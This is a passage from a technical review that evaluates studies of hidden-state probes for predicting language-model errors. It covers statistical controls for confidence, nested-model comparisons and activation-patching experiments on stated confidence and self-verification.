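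*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's own states contain information about its correctness that other models' states lack. Its probes read only the question and predict whether a model will answer it correctly. On full test sets, probes on other models' states did about as well as probes on the model's own, apart from a small advantage for Gemma 2 9B on factual questions. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so another model's chance of success is a good stand-in for the model's own.

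Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, the model's own states now had an advantage of 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC over the other model's in all nine comparisons, but they had none on mathematics. The selection probably exaggerates the advantage, because any sign that the other model succeeded is misleading on these questions. A model may have some private information about whether it can recall a fact, but this information appears to be a small part of what such probes use.

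### Errors that a probe misses

Internal signals show a similar weakness on long mathematical solutions. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) sorted wrong solutions from two Qwen3 models by restarting the model from many points along each one. Some solutions had a fatal step, after which the model's chance of reaching the right answer stayed at 10% or less. The rest were near misses, which resemble errors that vary between samples. After a fatal step, the model nearly always ends up wrong, as it does with a self-consistent error, although it may reach a different wrong answer each time.

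Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether the final answer was right. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.77 for a classifier that used only features of the written text, such as how often the model backtracked. They counted an error as missed if the probe gave the answer at least a 50% chance of being right. By that measure, the probe missed 47% of near misses and 81% of solutions with a fatal step. This difference shrank but remained after they controlled for length, difficulty, the position of the answer and the initial chance of success.

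A probe that overlooks one kind of error can be missing information that another probe finds in the same hidden states. Subhnil and colleagues trained a second probe on the same layers, using the success rates from the restarts as targets for the wrong solutions. The first probe scored a solution with a fatal step above a near miss 76% of the time, and the second did so only 40% of the time. The two probes also differed in their attention and training schedule, so the new targets may not be the only cause of the difference.

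## Statistical controls: removing or holding fixed the confidence

A probe may rank errors well partly because it detects the model's confidence at an earlier layer. To check for this, researchers can hold the confidence fixed by comparing only answers with about the same top probability, or remove it by subtracting what the confidence predicts from both the signal and the outcome. Either control can show that a signal adds information beyond the confidence, but not that the signal comes from a separate process.

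### The path through the layers

Eusebi and colleagues took their path features from nine instruction-tuned models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered five sets of four-option questions: general knowledge (MMLU), reading comprehension (CosmosQA), common sense (HellaSwag), choosing a reply in a dialogue (HaluDial) and choosing a summary of a document (HaluSum).

Write $m_\ell$ for the vector that layer $\ell$'s MLP adds at the last prompt position, and $s_\ell$ for the running total up to that layer. The features describe four aspects of the path:

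- how large each step is compared with the average step, and how much of the path's length lies behind it
- whether a step points the same way as the previous step and the running total
- how closely the steps and the running total point towards the endpoint, $s_L$
- how direct the path is, measured as $\lVert s_\ell \rVert$ divided by the combined length of the steps so far

Two steps of length 1 have a directness of 1 if they point in the same direction, 1.41/2 = 0.71 if they are at right angles, and 0 if they point in opposite directions. Some of the eleven features duplicate each other. For example, curvature is one minus the cosine between consecutive steps, and that cosine is also a feature.

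The probe receives each feature twice, once unchanged and once multiplied by the confidence, so a sharp turn can count for more when the model is confident. This also gives the probe the confidence itself, because one feature always equals 1 and its product with the confidence is the confidence. That feature compares the directions of the running total and the endpoint at the last layer, where the two are the same.

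Eusebi and colleagues found a lower AURC than the baseline's in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and dataset. Without the confidence, the path features still won in 35. Averaging their published results over the nine models gives these AURCs (lower is better):

| Questions | Max-softmax confidence | Path features | Path features and confidence | Probe on raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.211 | 0.174 | 0.165 | 0.166 |
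| CosmosQA | 0.035 | 0.038 | 0.033 | 0.031 |
| HellaSwag | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.109 | 0.105 |
| HaluDial | 0.233 | 0.177 | 0.171 | 0.144 |
| HaluSum | 0.342 | 0.176 | 0.174 | 0.108 |

The path features alone did worse than the baseline on CosmosQA, where the baseline was strongest. On HaluSum their AURC was half the baseline's, but they missed much of the information in the raw activations.

Some of the smaller gains could come from very few answers. Each test set has 2,000 questions, and two errors at the very top of the ranking add 0.0077 to the AURC, nearly as much as the probe's whole gain of 0.0079 for Qwen2.5 72B on CosmosQA. Qwen2.5 72B's risk-coverage curves show a spike of errors among its most confident answers on every dataset. But a few errors can't explain the gain of 0.167 on HaluSum.

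Eusebi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between the gain and the baseline's AURC. They say that the gains grow with the baseline's miscalibration, but AURC doesn't measure calibration. Part of the correlation is also arithmetic, because a baseline AURC of 0.015 can't fall by more than 0.015.

The 41 wins also combine the effect of the activations with that of the marked answers, which the baseline didn't use. A predictor trained on the four option probabilities and the chosen letter would have separated the two effects.

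### Answers with the same confidence

Eusebi and colleagues held confidence nearly fixed by pairing right and wrong answers whose confidence differed by at most 0.02. They drew the pairs from the most confident 30% of Llama 3.2 3B's answers, matching errors the probe had flagged with right answers it had not. They then averaged the paths of the right answers and those of the wrong answers over the 100 pairs on which the probe's estimates differed most. The two average paths diverged mainly in the second half of the network, where the size of the steps mattered most.

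These pairs show what the probe responds to, but they can't show that it works at a fixed confidence, because they include only cases the probe got right. Suppose 200 of 600 confident answers are wrong. Flagging answers by coin toss would catch about 100 of the errors and clear about 200 of the right answers, enough for about 100 "successful" pairs. A fair test would pair wrong answers with right ones by confidence alone, then count how often the probe rates the wrong one as more likely to be wrong.

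It is also hard to tell from the probe's weights how errors happen. Eusebi and colleagues describe Qwen2.5 14B's errors on HaluSum as an early commitment followed by a late correction. But in the middle layers, early alignment with the endpoint raises the probe's estimate that the answer is right. Because so many features overlap, the weight on each one depends heavily on which others the probe uses.

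A better test sorts all answers into bins by confidence and computes each score's AUROC within each bin. The probe beat max-softmax confidence in nearly every bin. Outside the highest bin, the baseline scored only about 0.5 to 0.6, mostly because of the binning itself.

If all the answers in a bin had exactly the same confidence, every pair would be a tie and the baseline's AUROC would be 0.5, however good it was overall. In a narrow bin it can do only slightly better. Suppose the confidence is perfectly calibrated and spreads evenly over a bin of width $w$ around a midpoint $m$. Two random answers then differ by $w/3$ on average, and the earlier formula for the best AUROC gives

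$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{w}{12\,m(1-m)}$$

| Range of confidence | AUROC of a perfectly calibrated confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.53 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0.68 |
| 0.25 to 1 (all answers) | 0.77 |

Even a flawless confidence score would therefore show much the same pattern, performing near chance in most bins and clearly better in the top one. Statisticians call this effect range restriction. It affects the top bin less because an answer with a confidence of 0.99 would be one-tenth as likely to be wrong as one with a confidence of 0.90.

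Binning by the probe's score would make the probe look just as weak. For example, two scores could each be high for 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and be independent of each other within both groups. Each then has an AUROC of 0.80 overall. Among answers where the first score is high, the first has an AUROC of 0.5 and the second still has 0.80. The reverse is true among answers where the second score is high.

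Within each bin, the probe's own AUROC is the informative number. Confidence hardly varies within a narrow bin, so a probe that ranks answers well there must use other information. That information may still come from the output probabilities. For example, two questions can both have a top probability of 0.60, while the other options have probabilities of 0.38, 0.01 and 0.01 on one question and 0.14, 0.13 and 0.13 on the other. Their entropies are 0.77 and 1.11 nats, so holding the top probability fixed leaves a good deal of output information that a probe can use.

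### Selecting confident errors

Range restriction becomes more severe when researchers use confidence to select the errors but not the correct answers. In *Watching the Wrong Thing*, Gavin_Lee (2026) audited two classifiers that decide whether a speech recording is real or synthetic, aiming to show that internal signals are more trustworthy than the classifier's confidence. The first analysis scored confidence only on successful attacks, which are recordings with small, deliberate changes that move the classifier's output to the wrong side of its decision boundary. The selection therefore already depended on the score under test.

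Separating natural errors from attacks reversed the result. On recordings similar to the training data, the smaller classifier's confidence predicted its natural errors with an AUROC of 0.954, while the best internal monitor scored 0.659.

Nearly all of these 102 errors were synthetic recordings that the classifier mistook for real speech. A score could therefore appear to detect errors by separating synthetic recordings from real ones. Among synthetic recordings alone, the confidence still had an AUROC of 0.893, so that separation explains only a small part of its success. The larger classifier made seven natural errors on similar recordings, too few to confirm the result.

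The monitors measured how far a recording's activations lay from those typical of its class. They were not trained on labeled errors, and a probe that was might have done better. The monitors detected attacks much better than natural errors. One separated attacked recordings from untouched ones with an AUROC of 0.987, but its AUROC was 0.851 against harmlessly altered recordings, such as MP3 copies. Gavin_Lee could therefore have reported a nearly perfect internal monitor and a poor confidence score for the same classifier by choosing which recordings to compare.

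### Partial correlation

Carmichael uses regression to remove the effect of confidence, rather than sorting answers into bins. He trained linear probes on the middle layers of language models as they read Wikipedia text, and measured how well each probe's score tracks the loss at each token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

The method replaces every value by its rank, predicts the ranks of the probe score and of the loss from the rank of the confidence, and correlates what the predictions leave over. Write $s$ for the probe score, $\ell$ for the loss, $c$ for the confidence and $\rho$ for a rank correlation. With one control, the result is

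$$\rho_{s\ell \cdot c} = \frac{\rho_{s\ell} - \rho_{sc}\,\rho_{\ell c}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{sc}^2)(1-\rho_{\ell c}^2)}}$$

If the probe score and the loss have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and each has a correlation of −0.6 with the confidence, the numerator of the partial correlation is 0.5 − 0.36 = 0.14 and the denominator is 0.64. The partial correlation is therefore 0.22. More than half of the original correlation came from what both share with the confidence.

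On the smallest GPT-2 model, the correlation fell from 0.514 to 0.289 after Carmichael controlled for the confidence and the length of the activation vector. Across 14 models, the two controls removed an average of 60.3% of the correlation (range 43.8% to 75.8%). The smallest reduction was on GPT-2, so the best-known example is more favourable to the probe than the other 13.

These percentages depend on whether the correlation is squared. The squared correlation is the share of variation in one set of ranks that the other predicts. For GPT-2, it falls from 0.264 to 0.084, a loss of 68%. The unsquared correlation falls from 0.514 to 0.289, which is 56% of the original figure, but this doesn't mean that 56% of the information in the probe is independent of confidence.

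A straight-line regression can also fail to remove all of the confidence's effect if the true relation is curved. Carmichael tested this by training a small neural network to predict the loss from the confidence and the activation length, then controlling for the network's predictions. The remaining correlation was 0.319, no lower than before, so a curved relation doesn't seem to explain it.

The rest of the output distribution explains more. Adding the entropy of the output as a third control gave these results:

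| Controls | GPT-2 124M | Qwen 2.5 7B | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.514 | 0.650 | 0.175 |
| Confidence and activation length | 0.289 | 0.240 | 0.107 |
| Confidence, activation length and entropy | 0.211 | 0.103 | 0.035 |

Also controlling for entropy removed 27% of the remaining correlation on GPT-2 and 57% on Qwen. Carmichael treats partial correlations up to 0.15 as too weak to be usable, and Qwen's is below that limit. The Qwen probe therefore clearly adds information beyond the top probability, but much less beyond the full output distribution.

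### The final-layer control

As a stricter control, Carmichael trained a network with 64 hidden units to predict the loss from the last layer's activations, then controlled for its prediction as well as the confidence and activation length. The remaining correlation between the probe and the loss was 0.140 on GPT-2, with the probe on layer 8 of 12, and 0.137 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

The Qwen result suggests that this network did not extract everything relevant from the last layer. Entropy is a function of the last layer's activations, so a network that fully used them should leave about as little correlation as entropy does, or less. The network left 0.137, while entropy left 0.103. Computing entropy requires a sum over the whole vocabulary, which is hard for a small network to learn from examples. Carmichael tried up to 512 hidden units on Qwen and got stable results, but a wider network trained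 the same way could have the same difficulty.

The 0.140 on GPT-2 is harder to dismiss because the final-layer network removed more than entropy did. It shows that a simple probe on a middle layer can find information that this particular network misses in the last layer. A control that combined the network with entropy, energy and the gap between the top logits would test more directly whether the output lacks that information.

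### Models where almost nothing remains

In some models, the correlation nearly vanishes after the controls:

| Model | After removing confidence and activation length | After adding the final-layer control |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.105 | 0.043 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.106 | 0.003 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.286 | 0.120 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.091 | 0.031 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.093 | −0.002 |
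| Mistral 7B | 0.313 | 0.156 |

The Pythia research models were trained on the same data, with nearly the same method, at every size. The two sizes with low scores, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, both have 24 layers with 16 attention heads each. The other six sizes scored between 0.21 and 0.38 before the final-layer control. Carmichael concludes that architecture determines whether the signal survives training. Architecture can't be the only factor, because Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers, number of heads and width, yet score 0.313 and 0.093.

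His significance test for the Pythia models adds little to this. Eight sizes form 28 possible pairs, and the two lowest scores always produce the largest gap from the rest, so anyone who picks that pair after seeing the scores will get a p-value of 1/28, or 0.036. Another 1.4B model, trained on a deduplicated version of the data, is better evidence; it scored 0.100.

The pattern is less tidy in earlier checkpoints of the same models. Pythia 1.4B scored 0.314 after 1,000 training steps, 0.113 after 32,000, 0.214 after 64,000 and 0.106 at the end, after 143,000. Pythia 1B dropped to 0.134 at step 16,000 and then recovered. If training had stopped at step 64,000, both models would have counted as having the signal. The 1.4B model ended up better at predicting text than the 1B model, even though it had lost the signal.

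A model with a low score here can still have an internal signal about its answers. Llama 3.1 8B has almost no signal left after controlling for confidence in Carmichael's test, but the path features improved the AURC of its instruction-tuned version on all five sets of questions. Zhao and colleagues' graph classifier also detected wrong reasoning steps in that version. The studies measure different outcomes, and only Carmichael's tests prediction of the next token in an existing text.

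### Token loss is not answer correctness

Among tokens with the same confidence, token loss mainly reflects correctness, meaning whether the model's top token matched the text. If it matched, the loss is exactly minus the logarithm of the confidence. At a confidence of 0.9, a match gives a loss of 0.11 and a mismatch gives a loss of at least 2.30.

But a prediction that does not match the text is often not a mistake. After "The museum opened in", an article may continue with a year, a month or a city, so a model that predicted a year is not wrong if the article names a city. A model can also write a false answer fluently, giving a high probability to every word. An internal signal would be most useful for detecting these confident errors, but Carmichael's probes hardly detected them. On fluent falsehoods from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the probes' AUROCs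 for three models were 0.499, 0.568 and 0.556, where 0.5 is chance.

He also applied the probes, without further training, to questions from SQuAD (reading comprehension), MedQA (medical exams) and TruthfulQA. For each model he flagged the 20% of answers that the probe rated worst and the 20% with the lowest average confidence. Then he counted the wrong answers that only the probe had flagged. They made up between 10.9% and 13.4% of all errors in seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset. The other two were Phi-3 Mini on SQuAD, at 6.6%, and on MedQA, at 4.1%.

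A random score would also catch errors that confidence misses. If confidence has already flagged a share $c$ of the errors, a random score that flags 20% of the answers catches another $0.2(1-c)$ of the errors on average. Qwen 2.5 7B got 40% of the medical questions wrong. If the 20% of answers with the lowest confidence were all wrong, $c$ is 0.5 and the random score adds 10%. If only 60% of them were wrong, $c$ is 0.3 and it adds 14%. The probe added 13.4%, which is between the two.

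Carmichael notes that he didn't compute what share of the errors a random score would catch on these questions. On Wikipedia text, where an error means a token with a loss above the median, GPT-2's probe caught 14.9% of the errors at the same flag rate, compared with 13.0% for a random score. The two flagged sets can also cover up to 40% of the answers together. Lowering the confidence threshold until it flagged as many answers as both sets combined might catch more errors than adding the probe does, especially since the answers flagged by confidence were more often wrong.

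### Probes and uncertain answers

Better use of uncertain cases can explain part of a probe's lead, even without a statistical control. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper et al., 2023) compared two ways of getting answers from the older language models GPT2-XL and GPT-J on questions with two options. One method takes the answer to which the model assigns the higher probability. The other gives the model a question with a candidate answer and uses a linear probe on the last layer to judge whether the answer is correct. This comparison measures how well each method chooses an answer rather than how well it detects errors in the model's own answer, but it raises the same problem of how to interpret the probe's lead.

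The probe was more accurate on all three datasets: yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), science questions (SciQ) and statements to judge true or false (CREAK). These are the accuracies for GPT-J:

| Method | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probabilities | 61.8% | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| Probe | 62.5% | 88.6% | 71.0% |
| Weighted average of the two | 62.7% | 90.5% | 71.3% |

Liu and colleagues found that, on datasets other than CREAK, most disagreements between the probe and the model occurred where at least one of the two had low confidence. They attribute much of the probe's advantage to better calibration on these uncertain answers. Some researchers had read such an advantage as a sign that a model "knows" the truth and says something else. If so, the probe should often be confidently right where the model is confidently wrong, but Liu and colleagues found many such cases only on CREAK.

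When there are two options, recalibrating confidence with an increasing function that maps 0.5 to 0.5 can't change accuracy, because the same option stays ahead. The probe's gain in accuracy comes from questions where it switches the answer on weak evidence. Suppose the model gives 0.9 to "yes" on 100 questions, and the probe gives 0.55 to "no" on all of them. If the probe is calibrated, it is right on 55 questions and the model on 45. The probe gains ten percentage points, although it is close to undecided on each question. The model's main fault here is that it gives 0.9 to an answer that is right only 45% of the time.

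The weighted average shows that each method contributed useful information. On SciQ, it scored nearly two points higher than the probe, so the model's probabilities contained information that the linear probe missed.

The probe also had the advantage of training on labeled answers, while the model's probabilities came from a single prompt with no examples. On CREAK, those probabilities did no better than chance, and Liu and colleagues think a better prompt probably exists. Most of the probe's lead disappeared when they trained GPT2-XL itself on correct answers. The trained model's probabilities beat the probe on the original model by 6.9% on SciQ and 4.0% on CREAK, while the probe stayed ahead by 1.7% on BoolQ.

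*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports a similar change after a much smaller adjustment. Probes on hidden states matched or beat the output-side scores before any recalibration, but after Platt scaling of both, the output-side scores generally had the lower calibration error. A linear probe kept the best Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong).

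### Comparing nested models

A more direct way to measure the information an internal signal adds is to train one predictor on output-side features and another on those features plus the internal signal, then calculate the gain in AUROC. Statisticians call these two predictors nested models.

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured this gain for a Qwen model and a Llama model on two cybersecurity tasks. One task required recalling the catalogue number of an attack technique or software weakness, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained a number that doesn't exist. The other used multiple-choice questions. The baseline combined the question, the answer, the answer's text, length and format, and scores that included token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers. Both predictors learned from the same marked answers.

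| Model and task | Output-side baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, catalogue numbers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 (0.001 to 0.003) |
| Llama, catalogue numbers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 (0.001 to 0.008) |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 (0.019 to 0.039) |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 (0.045 to 0.075) |

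Hidden states detected invented catalogue numbers with an AUROC of 0.944 but added only 0.002 to the baseline. For Qwen, the catalogue numbers alone gave an AUROC of 0.983, because the predictor could learn which ones tend to be false. On multiple choice, hidden states had a lower AUROC but added much more to the baseline.

The gain from hidden states also depends on what the baseline includes. Llama usually explained its choice, and adding its whole reply to the baseline cut the gain from 0.060 to 0.039. Removing the token probabilities and agreement scores increased the gain but made the combined detector worse, so a large gain can simply reflect a weak baseline.

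The choice of output-side score matters even in a plain comparison. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) studies language models that write code by diffusion. For one of these models, it reports an AUROC of 0.842 for a probe, 0.798 for one output-side score and 0.838 for token entropy. The probe's lead is 0.044 over the first score but only 0.004 over token entropy.

The baseline should also include question difficulty. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tried to predict from the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning whether it would solve a logic puzzle. Hidden states raised AUROC by 0.153 over token probabilities alone. When the baseline also included simple facts about the puzzle, such as proof length, the gain was 0.053 (interval −0.006 to 0.109), which is consistent with no gain or with a gain of 0.1.

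Kirin also held the question fixed by comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same puzzle. The probe ranked the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 52% for the token probabilities and puzzle features, so puzzle difficulty can't fully explain the probe's result. But a simple classifier given only the words of the prompt and those 48 tokens reached 75%, so the signal was in the visible text as well as in the hidden states.

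An early version of Kirin's combined predictor shows how a nested comparison can go wrong. It compressed the hidden states and the output-side features together. Because there were 24,576 hidden dimensions and only a handful of output-side features, the latter kept almost no weight, and the predictor was effectively the hidden-state probe alone. Compressing only the hidden states and then adding the other features fixed this.

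A sound test of added information can follow these steps:

1. Choose the baseline before looking at the results. Include several output-side scores, the answer's text and length, and features of the question such as its subject and difficulty.
2. Train predictors with and without the internal signal on the same marked answers. Use validation data to choose the best type for each, and allow both to fit curves.
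3. Test both on the same new questions. Keep all answers to a question together, so that none of them appear in training while others appear in the test.
4. Draw many random samples of the test questions, with replacement, and compute the difference between the two AUROCs each time. The middle 95% of these differences gives an interval for the gain. Separate intervals for the two AUROCs are a poor substitute, because both predictors face the same easy and hard questions and much of their random variation cancels out.
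5. Repeat the test with different splits of the data. In Kirin's study, the gain ranged from 0.052 to 0.064 over 31 arbitrary ways of dividing the questions, and its interval excluded zero in 16 of them.

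## Interventions: does a separate process assess the answer?

To find out whether a separate computation produces an internal signal, researchers have to change activations while the model runs and see what else changes. Zhao and colleagues did this when they repaired two reasoning steps, but they changed the computation behind the answer. Google DeepMind's experiments on answers that a model has already given are the most direct search for a separate assessment.

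### Where stated confidence comes from

Kumaran and colleagues studied how Gemma 3 27B produces the confidence it states in words. The model first answered trivia questions. A second prompt then repeated each question and answer, followed by a line break and a request to choose one of ten ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Activations at a token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the activations at the line break can't depend on the request. If changing them changes the rating, the rating depends on something the model computed before the request.

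They intervened at the line break in four ways, one layer at a time, and used the next token as a control:

- **Steering.** They took the average activations for 25 answers rated "Almost certain", subtracted the average for 25 rated "No chance", and added a small multiple of the difference. This raised the ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. The effect was strongest at layers 21 to 25 of 62.
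- **Patching.** They replaced the embeddings of the answer's tokens with averages, which pushed the rating down to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone, at layer 25, recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence. At the next token the figure was −1.4%.
- **Ablation.** They replaced the activations at the line break with an average over many questions, which partly disrupted the ratings.
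- **Swapping.** They moved the activations from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating, and the high rating fell. Moving them between two questions with high ratings didn't have this effect.

The swap is the most informative of these interventions because the two questions have different answers, so it must transfer something like a rating, and not only the content of the answer.

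Strong steering pushed the activations outside their normal range. Their cosine similarity to the originals fell to about 0.992, while for 95% of pairs of ordinary questions the similarity between activations is above 0.998. An equally large disturbance at the next token had no effect, so general damage probably doesn't explain the effect of steering.

To trace how the assessment reaches the final token, Kumaran and colleagues also stopped some tokens from attending to others. With a short prompt, cutting the link from the final token to the line break changed the rating in about 21% of cases, compared with 10% for a control link. Cutting the final token's links to the question and answer changed no more ratings than the control did. The model therefore seems to gather the assessment at the line break and retrieve it later. With the longer prompt, cutting the link to the line break had no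 effect, probably because the information could still reach the final token through the more than one hundred tokens in between.

They also intervened at the last token before the answer, whose activations produce the answer's first token, but none of these interventions changed the rating. They take this as evidence against a first-order account, in which the rating is read from the signal that produced the answer. But the answer was already in the prompt, so the model could have retrieved the same fact again while reading it. The null result makes it unlikely that the rating comes from a value stored at that one token. It doesn't show that the later assessment uses different knowledge or different parts of the network.

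The answer's probabilities also leave much of the variation in the ratings unexplained. In a linear regression, six summaries of the token log-probabilities, including the mean, the lowest value and the first token's value, together explained 10.0% of the variance in the ratings. Adding the activations at the line break explained another 38%. The summaries covered only the tokens the model chose, so the probabilities might explain more if the analysis included entropy or nonlinear relations.

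The extra variance is in what the model reports, which doesn't necessarily track whether it is right. The average log-probability predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for the stated rating. Some of the 38% could come from the topic or from how familiar a name looks.

Two further results limit the account's scope. Magistral Small reasons at length before it answers. In this model, patching and swapping worked as before, but ablating the line break had no effect. Information about confidence was also present near the end of the reasoning, so the model had another source for it. Kumaran and colleagues call the line break the dominant pathway but not the only one. They also argue that a model reading its answer back has exactly the same activations as when it wrote the answer. This is true only if the text before the answer is identical, but the first prompt had placed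 the rating instructions before the question. The experiments therefore test a model that is rereading its answer.

### Three targets in one experiment

In a follow-up on error detection, Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma answer 7,227 trivia questions, of which it got 75.5% right. They then showed it each question with its own answer, asked whether the answer was correct, yes or no, and then asked for a second answer. Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, so it flagged 32% of its errors.

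They used several scores to predict what would happen, including a linear probe on the activations at the line break after the answer. The AUROCs depend heavily on the target:

| Target | Answers tested | Log-probability | Stated confidence | Combined behavioural scores | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the first answer right? | All | 0.76 | 0.74 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Will the model flag its error? | Wrong answers | 0.481 | 0.737 | 0.715 | 0.958 |
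| Will the changed answer be right? | Wrong answers that the model changed | 0.518 | 0.524 | 0.475 | 0.614 |

(An appendix table gives 0.530 and 0.703 for the first two scores on error flagging, and the caption of a plot gives 0.892 for the probe.)

On the same set of questions, log-probability ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.76, slightly better than stated confidence, so the 0.481 does not show that output probabilities fail to detect errors. Log-probability was at chance on the other two targets, which concern only wrong answers: which of them the model would flag, and which of the changed answers would be right.

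As an error detector, the yes-or-no verdict is weaker than log-probability. Its AUROC is only 0.5 + (0.98 − 0.68)/2 = 0.65, because it accepts most wrong answers. A probe that predicted every verdict perfectly, and nothing else, would also score 0.65. The strength of the verdict (the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no") may do better. Tan and colleagues' similar score, the probability of "True", did slightly better than token probability on ordinary errors. The probe's score correlates at 0.46 with whether the first answer was right, but Kumaran and colleagues don't report how well the probe or the verdict's strength predicts this in AUROC, so their study doesn't show that either one beats the output-side baseline.

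The flagging result is more relevant to whether a separate process exists. If the model reached its verdict by checking whether the answer's log-probability was high enough, errors it flagged would have lower log-probabilities than errors it accepted, but the two hardly differ. The same holds in Qwen 2.5 7B, where log-probability predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.750 over all answers but only 0.534 among wrong ones. The verdict therefore isn't a readout of the average log-probability. It could still depend on other parts of the output distribution, such as the probability of rival answers, which were not tested.

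The probe, which reached 0.958, is best understood as detecting the model's own verdict early. It was trained on those verdicts, and its score has a correlation of 0.91 with the strength of the verdict that follows. The model has largely settled its verdict before it reads the request for one. A predictor that used only the words and lengths of the question and answer reached 0.564, so the probe isn't relying on obvious features of the text.

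Kumaran and colleagues also argue that the probe measures something other than how well the model knows the topic. They trained a second probe to predict how often the model gets a question right over 20 samples, and found that the two probes' weight vectors were almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.007. But probes with perpendicular weights can still give similar scores. If two activations always have equal values, for example, a probe that uses only the first and one that uses only the second have a cosine of 0 and identical scores. In their own data, a probe trained on verdicts in another task (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) predicted the trivia verdicts with an AUROC of 0.934, although its weights had a cosine of only 0.13 with those of the trivia probe. Their regressions are better evidence, because the line-break probe still helped to predict changes of answer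 after they controlled for the sampled success rate.

For the last target, the model changed 856 wrong answers, and roughly a third of the new answers were right. An uninformative score would have a standard error of about 0.02, so the probe's 0.614 is clearly above chance and the combined scores' 0.475 is not clearly below it. The activations contain some information about which errors the model can fix, but not much.

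The probe did better, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.86, when the model had to correct wrong answers written by GPT-4o. The model had answered most of those questions correctly by itself, so the probe may mainly have detected whether the model knew the fact. The paper describes the behavioural scores as at or near chance in this test too, but its appendix reports AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.71 for those scores combined.

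Gemma accepted 59% of its own wrong answers to these questions. When other wrong answers were planted, it accepted 31% of plausible ones from GPT-4o, 11% of clearly wrong ones and 2% of unrelated ones. It can therefore assess answers it didn't produce. However, the model usually gives a planted answer a low probability as it reads, so a first-order signal could explain why it rejects these more often. Measuring the probability of each planted answer would have tested this.

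### Patching and ablating the verdict

Kumaran and colleagues then changed the activations behind the verdict and measured the effect with $d'$, a standard score for how well someone distinguishes two kinds of case. It converts the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers accepted into positions on a bell curve, then subtracts the second from the first. Shares of 98% and 68% give 2.05 − 0.47, or about 1.6, and equal shares give 0.

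In a sample of 1,000 questions, $d'$ was 1.17. Replacing the embeddings of the answer's tokens with averages lowered it to 0.09, since the model could no longer tell which answer it was judging. Restoring the original activations at a single token and layer brought much of it back:

| Token restored | Best layer | $d'$ | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the answer | 15 | 1.23 | About 100% |
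| Line break after the answer | 30 | 0.89 | 74% |
| Last token of the prompt | 35 | 1.25 | About 107% |

A probe could also read the verdict at the token after the line break, but restoring that token had no effect at any layer, so the model apparently doesn't use that copy.

Ablation gave different results. Replacing the activations at the line break with an average changed $d'$ by at most 0.06, so they aren't necessary. Doing the same to the last token of the answer lowered $d'$ to −0.21 at layer 22, but had no effect by layer 30. Between those layers, ablating both tokens lowered $d'$ more than ablating the answer token alone. At layer 27, $d'$ was 0.82 with the answer token ablated and 0.31 with both ablated. The gap also appeared at layer 28 (1.05 and 0.58) and in Qwen (0.93 and 0.45), so it is unlikely to be noise.

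The joint ablation indicates that the last token of the answer and the line break carry overlapping information. When the answer token is intact, the model can do without the line break, and when it isn't, the line break partly makes up for the loss. But the answer token holds both the answer and any assessment of it, so the effect of ablating it could come from losing either. The patching result is ambiguous in a similar way, because the restored line break may supply a finished assessment or just the identity of the answer, which later layers then assess. The swap experiment on stated confidence is evidence for a finished assessment, but Kumaran and colleagues don't report a similar swap for the verdict.

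None of these interventions could have changed the first answer or its probabilities, because the model had already written it. They show that the verdict depends on activations after the answer, but not that the model could still judge the answer after losing the computation that produced it, as two separate processes would imply.

### Directions that drive abstention

Steering can also change whether a model answers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B four-option factual questions with a fifth option to abstain. They built a high-confidence direction from 25 questions where the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 where this preference was weak. Adding this direction made the model abstain less, and subtracting it made it abstain more.

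This is good evidence that the direction affects behaviour, but the way Kumaran and colleagues built and applied it makes a separate process hard to identify. They built it from two groups of questions with different average probabilities of abstaining, 0.12 in the first and 0.27 in the second, and applied it at the last token of the prompt, where the model chooses its reply. The steering may therefore have only raised or lowered the logit for the fifth option, abstaining. They acknowledge that confidence may arise directly from producing the answer. They also found that stated confidence helped predict abstention after accounting for the output probabilities, although it was a poorer guide to correctness.

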